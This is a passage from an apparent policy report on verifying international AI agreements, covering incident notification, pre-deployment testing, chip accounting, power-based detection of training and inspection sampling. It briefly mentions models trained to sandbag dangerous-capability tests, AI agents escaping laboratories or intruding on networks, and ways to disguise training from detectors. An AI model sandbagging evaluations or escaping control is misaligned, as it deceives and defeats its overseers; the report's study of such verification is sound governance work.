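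Checking the weapons themselves would be no easier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say rules for AI-enabled weapons can be verified to a "very limited" degree today. They expect only limited improvement after five years of serious effort, because the weapons move around and armed forces will not reveal how they work.

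### Notification of incidents

A government can check part of this promise by comparing the notices it receives with its own security logs. Suppose Norra tells Sund about 30 intrusions by Norran AI agents in a year. Sund's security staff independently found 20, including 15 of those Norra reported. Norra therefore reported 75 per cent of the intrusions that Sund found. If it reported the same share of all intrusions, there were 40, and it did not report ten. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches.

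Sund can make this estimate without telling Norra what it has detected. The estimate will be too generous, though, if Norra mainly reports intrusions it expects Sund to find anyway. Sund could check for this by seeing whether Norra's notices ever mention an intrusion that Sund's own staff missed.

Failures inside Norra are much harder to check, because an agent that escapes in a Norran laboratory and never reaches Sund leaves nothing in Sund's logs. Inspectors would have to read the company's internal incident reports, which would also show them its security weaknesses. If Norra left out an incident, it could say the company had never told it, and Sund would have trouble disproving this. Sund could be moderately confident about intrusions into its own networks but not about failures that stayed inside Norra.

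### Testing before deployment

Two governments might promise to test every advanced model for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, before anyone uses it. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that includes proper safety testing among the claims outsiders should be able to verify. Inspectors would need to know which test the developer ran, the result, and whether the model in use is the one the developer tested.

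The developer wants to protect its model's weights, and the government wants to protect its test questions, since good questions about a weapon may reveal what it knows about building one. Lawfare describes how the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a way for organisations to inspect code together and then run it on each other's private data without seeing the data. The method can use confidential computing, in which hardware keeps a calculation secret even from the computer's owner. But the participants were on good terms, and nobody has shown that rival governments would trust the hardware.

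A developer could cheat by training its model to do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, or by retraining the model afterwards. A hash of the weights would reveal retraining, but only if inspectors could also examine the model in use. Such access is conceivable for a chatbot in a commercial data centre, but not for a targeting system on a warship. Honest developers would also have to repeat the test after every update.

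Baker and colleagues warn that confirming a model scored below some limit does not establish that the limit keeps anyone safe. If verification methods develop further, inspectors could become fairly confident about tests of declared commercial models, but they would still be largely unable to check military ones. Scott Bessent has proposed that the two governments compare testing methods, which would require no verification because neither would be promising to test anything.

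### Limits on large training runs

Researchers have worked out in more detail how to check limits on AI training than how to check any other promise about AI, but Washington and Beijing are not publicly negotiating such limits. A limit would usually be set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. European law, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that proposals for international bans set the threshold anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Inspectors would have to establish that declared chips were used only as their owners claimed and that nobody had a large hidden stock of chips.

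#### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chip accounting would start at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the chips. A registry could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such a registry as feasible in the near term.

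Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but cannot send it faster than light. A cheat could also move the chip's secret identifying key to another device, so the chip has to protect that key.

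Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but matched just 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

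Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The owners were not trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

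How much this matters depends on the limit. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A hidden site of that size could easily break a limit of 10²⁵ but would be nearly useless for breaking one of 10²⁷. Better training methods may change this, because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

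#### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector at a declared data centre has to tell training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. Training stands out because regular updates to the model's weights change the pattern of the chip's power use.

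The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases. The most effective disguise, which mixed small updates to only a fraction of the weights with long stretches of inference, cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power during an update raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

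This demonstration used only one chip, and a government would have years to invent a fifth trick. If 3 per cent of readings were wrong, checking each chip once in a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce 3,000 errors, so inspectors would need repeated readings or a second method. They would also need access to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether inspectors could instead detect training from a building's total power use. Training makes power use rise and fall in a steady rhythm, roughly once a second in the paper's examples, and inference does not. But this signal can disappear if the power equipment filters it out.

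Shavit's proposal would create the lasting evidence that random inspections lack. At random moments, built-in software on a chip would save a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The hash would remain even if the developer stopped the run before an inspector arrived. The developer would keep its training data, settings and intermediate versions. An inspector who later found the hash could demand these records and rerun parts of the training to check whether it produced that model.

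Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a Norran company owns 100,000 and uses 1,000 of them for a banned run lasting 30 days. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 1,000 will hold at least one from the run. A randomly chosen chip will then expose the run with a probability of 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, inspectors must examine

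ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 241 chips.

Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could find training runs of around 10²⁵ operations in a world with ten million chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, so finding runs of the same size would take roughly twice as many inspectors. Nobody has put this inspection system into use. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and a government with unlimited access to a chip could tamper with it, so inspectors would also have to look for physical damage.

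Other designs avoid relying on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device would hash all the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the original data from any moment. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes combining such devices with a check in which each government reruns samples of the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two compare results. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot version on a rack of H200s.

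In theory, a cryptographic proof could show that a computation ran as claimed without revealing anything else about it. Shavit considered such proofs far too inefficient for the largest training runs, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still lists seven open problems blocking practical use.

Engineers could also build a meter into each chip to count its operations. Ansari reports an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. Existing chips contain counters, but their makers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, including meters and proof of training, were the least mature.

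#### How much confidence this adds up to

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical and use security features inside chips, records of traffic between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. But the checks would not be fully independent if a country could both threaten its engineers and alter its equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

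Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the future. They say that governments cannot verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work. Their estimate assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites instead of using one huge building, but it depends on governments paying for special equipment and agreeing on a data centre that both sides trust.

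Finding a violation is useful only if there is time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop developing more advanced AI while their supply of computing power keeps growing. At first, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six months, because it would have more chips to cheat with. In the paper's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or almost 32 months if those costs are halved. These figures depend on assumed costs and growth rates, but they illustrate why an inspection system that works in the first year may be too slow in the third.

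Even a well-enforced limit on training would do little about several of the dangers nuclear powers face. A program that steers a drone or finds missile launchers in photographs may need far less computing power than the limit allows, and armed forces could adapt models that already exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that researchers at small secret data centres could keep improving their methods, although inspectors might stop them from using those methods at the largest sites, which are monitored.

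### Is an unverifiable promise worthless?

The harm from cheating on a promise that nobody can check depends on what was promised. A critic could say that such promises help only the side that plans to break them, and the Soviet germ weapons programme is good evidence for this view, since it grew after Moscow had signed a ban without inspectors. But if Norra keeps a human in charge of its nuclear weapons while Sund secretly automates its own, Norra faces a more dangerous neighbour but has given up little, because it wanted human control anyway. Norra could lose more by agreeing to stop training advanced models, because it might fall dangerously behind if Sund secretly continued.

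Leaders have their own reasons to keep the nuclear promise, since a machine that can start a nuclear war without them can also destroy their country by mistake. When cheating brings little benefit, even a small chance of getting caught can deter it. To deter Sund from building a banned missile, Norra needed a one in three chance of catching it. If Sund had only a tenth as much to gain and faced the same penalty, a chance of about 5 per cent would be enough. The nuclear promise is therefore most fragile when a government fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can give an order, because automation then looks more attractive.

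Promises about software have a close precedent in missile targeting. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries, and the United States and China made a similar promise in 1998. Neither side could check whether the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The United States set its missiles to fall in the open ocean, so an accidental launch would probably have killed far fewer people, whether or not Moscow believed the promise. However, the agreements were not disarmament and did nothing to stop a deliberate attack.

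Governments can also make their promises more believable without offering proof. Norra and Sund could exchange written doctrine that names the officers who must approve particular kinds of attack. Either country could hand over a false version, but its forces would have to train to follow the real one, and the other country could look for contradictions in their exercises. Lying in a detailed document is therefore riskier than lying in a vague summit statement.

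Officers could also demonstrate their procedures. Norra might show Sund's officers how a commander questions a computer's recommendation, using an invented target and a copy of the screen with secret data removed. This would prove only that Norra has such a procedure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would at least show each side when the other expects a person to step in.

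Unilateral declarations avoid long negotiations. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out its pledges. A declaration is more convincing when a government also does something that would be awkward to reverse. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it made that promise easier to believe by storing most of its warheads away from its missiles. That evidence becomes weaker as China puts more of its forces on alert.

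Each side will also use its own intelligence agencies. They are unlikely to see the code in a command system, but they may intercept an order, recruit an engineer or notice that a unit has stopped training officers for a task they used to do. Such intelligence can warn a government of a breach without giving it proof it can publish. If a government finds no sign of a breach, it cannot tell whether the other side is keeping its promise or hiding a breach well.

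The table compares the five promises on the assumption that a government is determined to cheat. The last column is a judgement about what inspectors could establish with the methods available in late 2026.

| Promise | What inspectors would examine | What they might also learn | How a government could cheat | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision on nuclear use | Launch equipment and the network that carries orders | How to block or forge a launch order | Install an automatic system elsewhere, or feed a false order to the crew | Very low |
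| Human approval of major operations | Approval records, with hashes sent in advance | How the armed forces find and choose targets | Enter an officer's name automatically, or approve everything unread | Low; somewhat better after a peacetime accident |
| Notification of incidents | Notices, compared with the other side's security logs | Weaknesses in companies' defences | Report only what the other side will probably discover | Moderate for intrusions across borders; low for failures at home |
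| Testing before deployment | The test, the result and a hash of the model in use | Model weights or dangerous test questions, unless secure computing protects them | Train the model to fail the test, or change it afterwards | Low to moderate for commercial models; very low for military ones |
| Limits on large training runs | Chip stocks, power use, network traffic and training records | Business secrets and the total computing power of a country | Hide chips, disguise training or spread it over small sites | Moderate for finding very large sites; low for what chips are doing or for small hidden sites |
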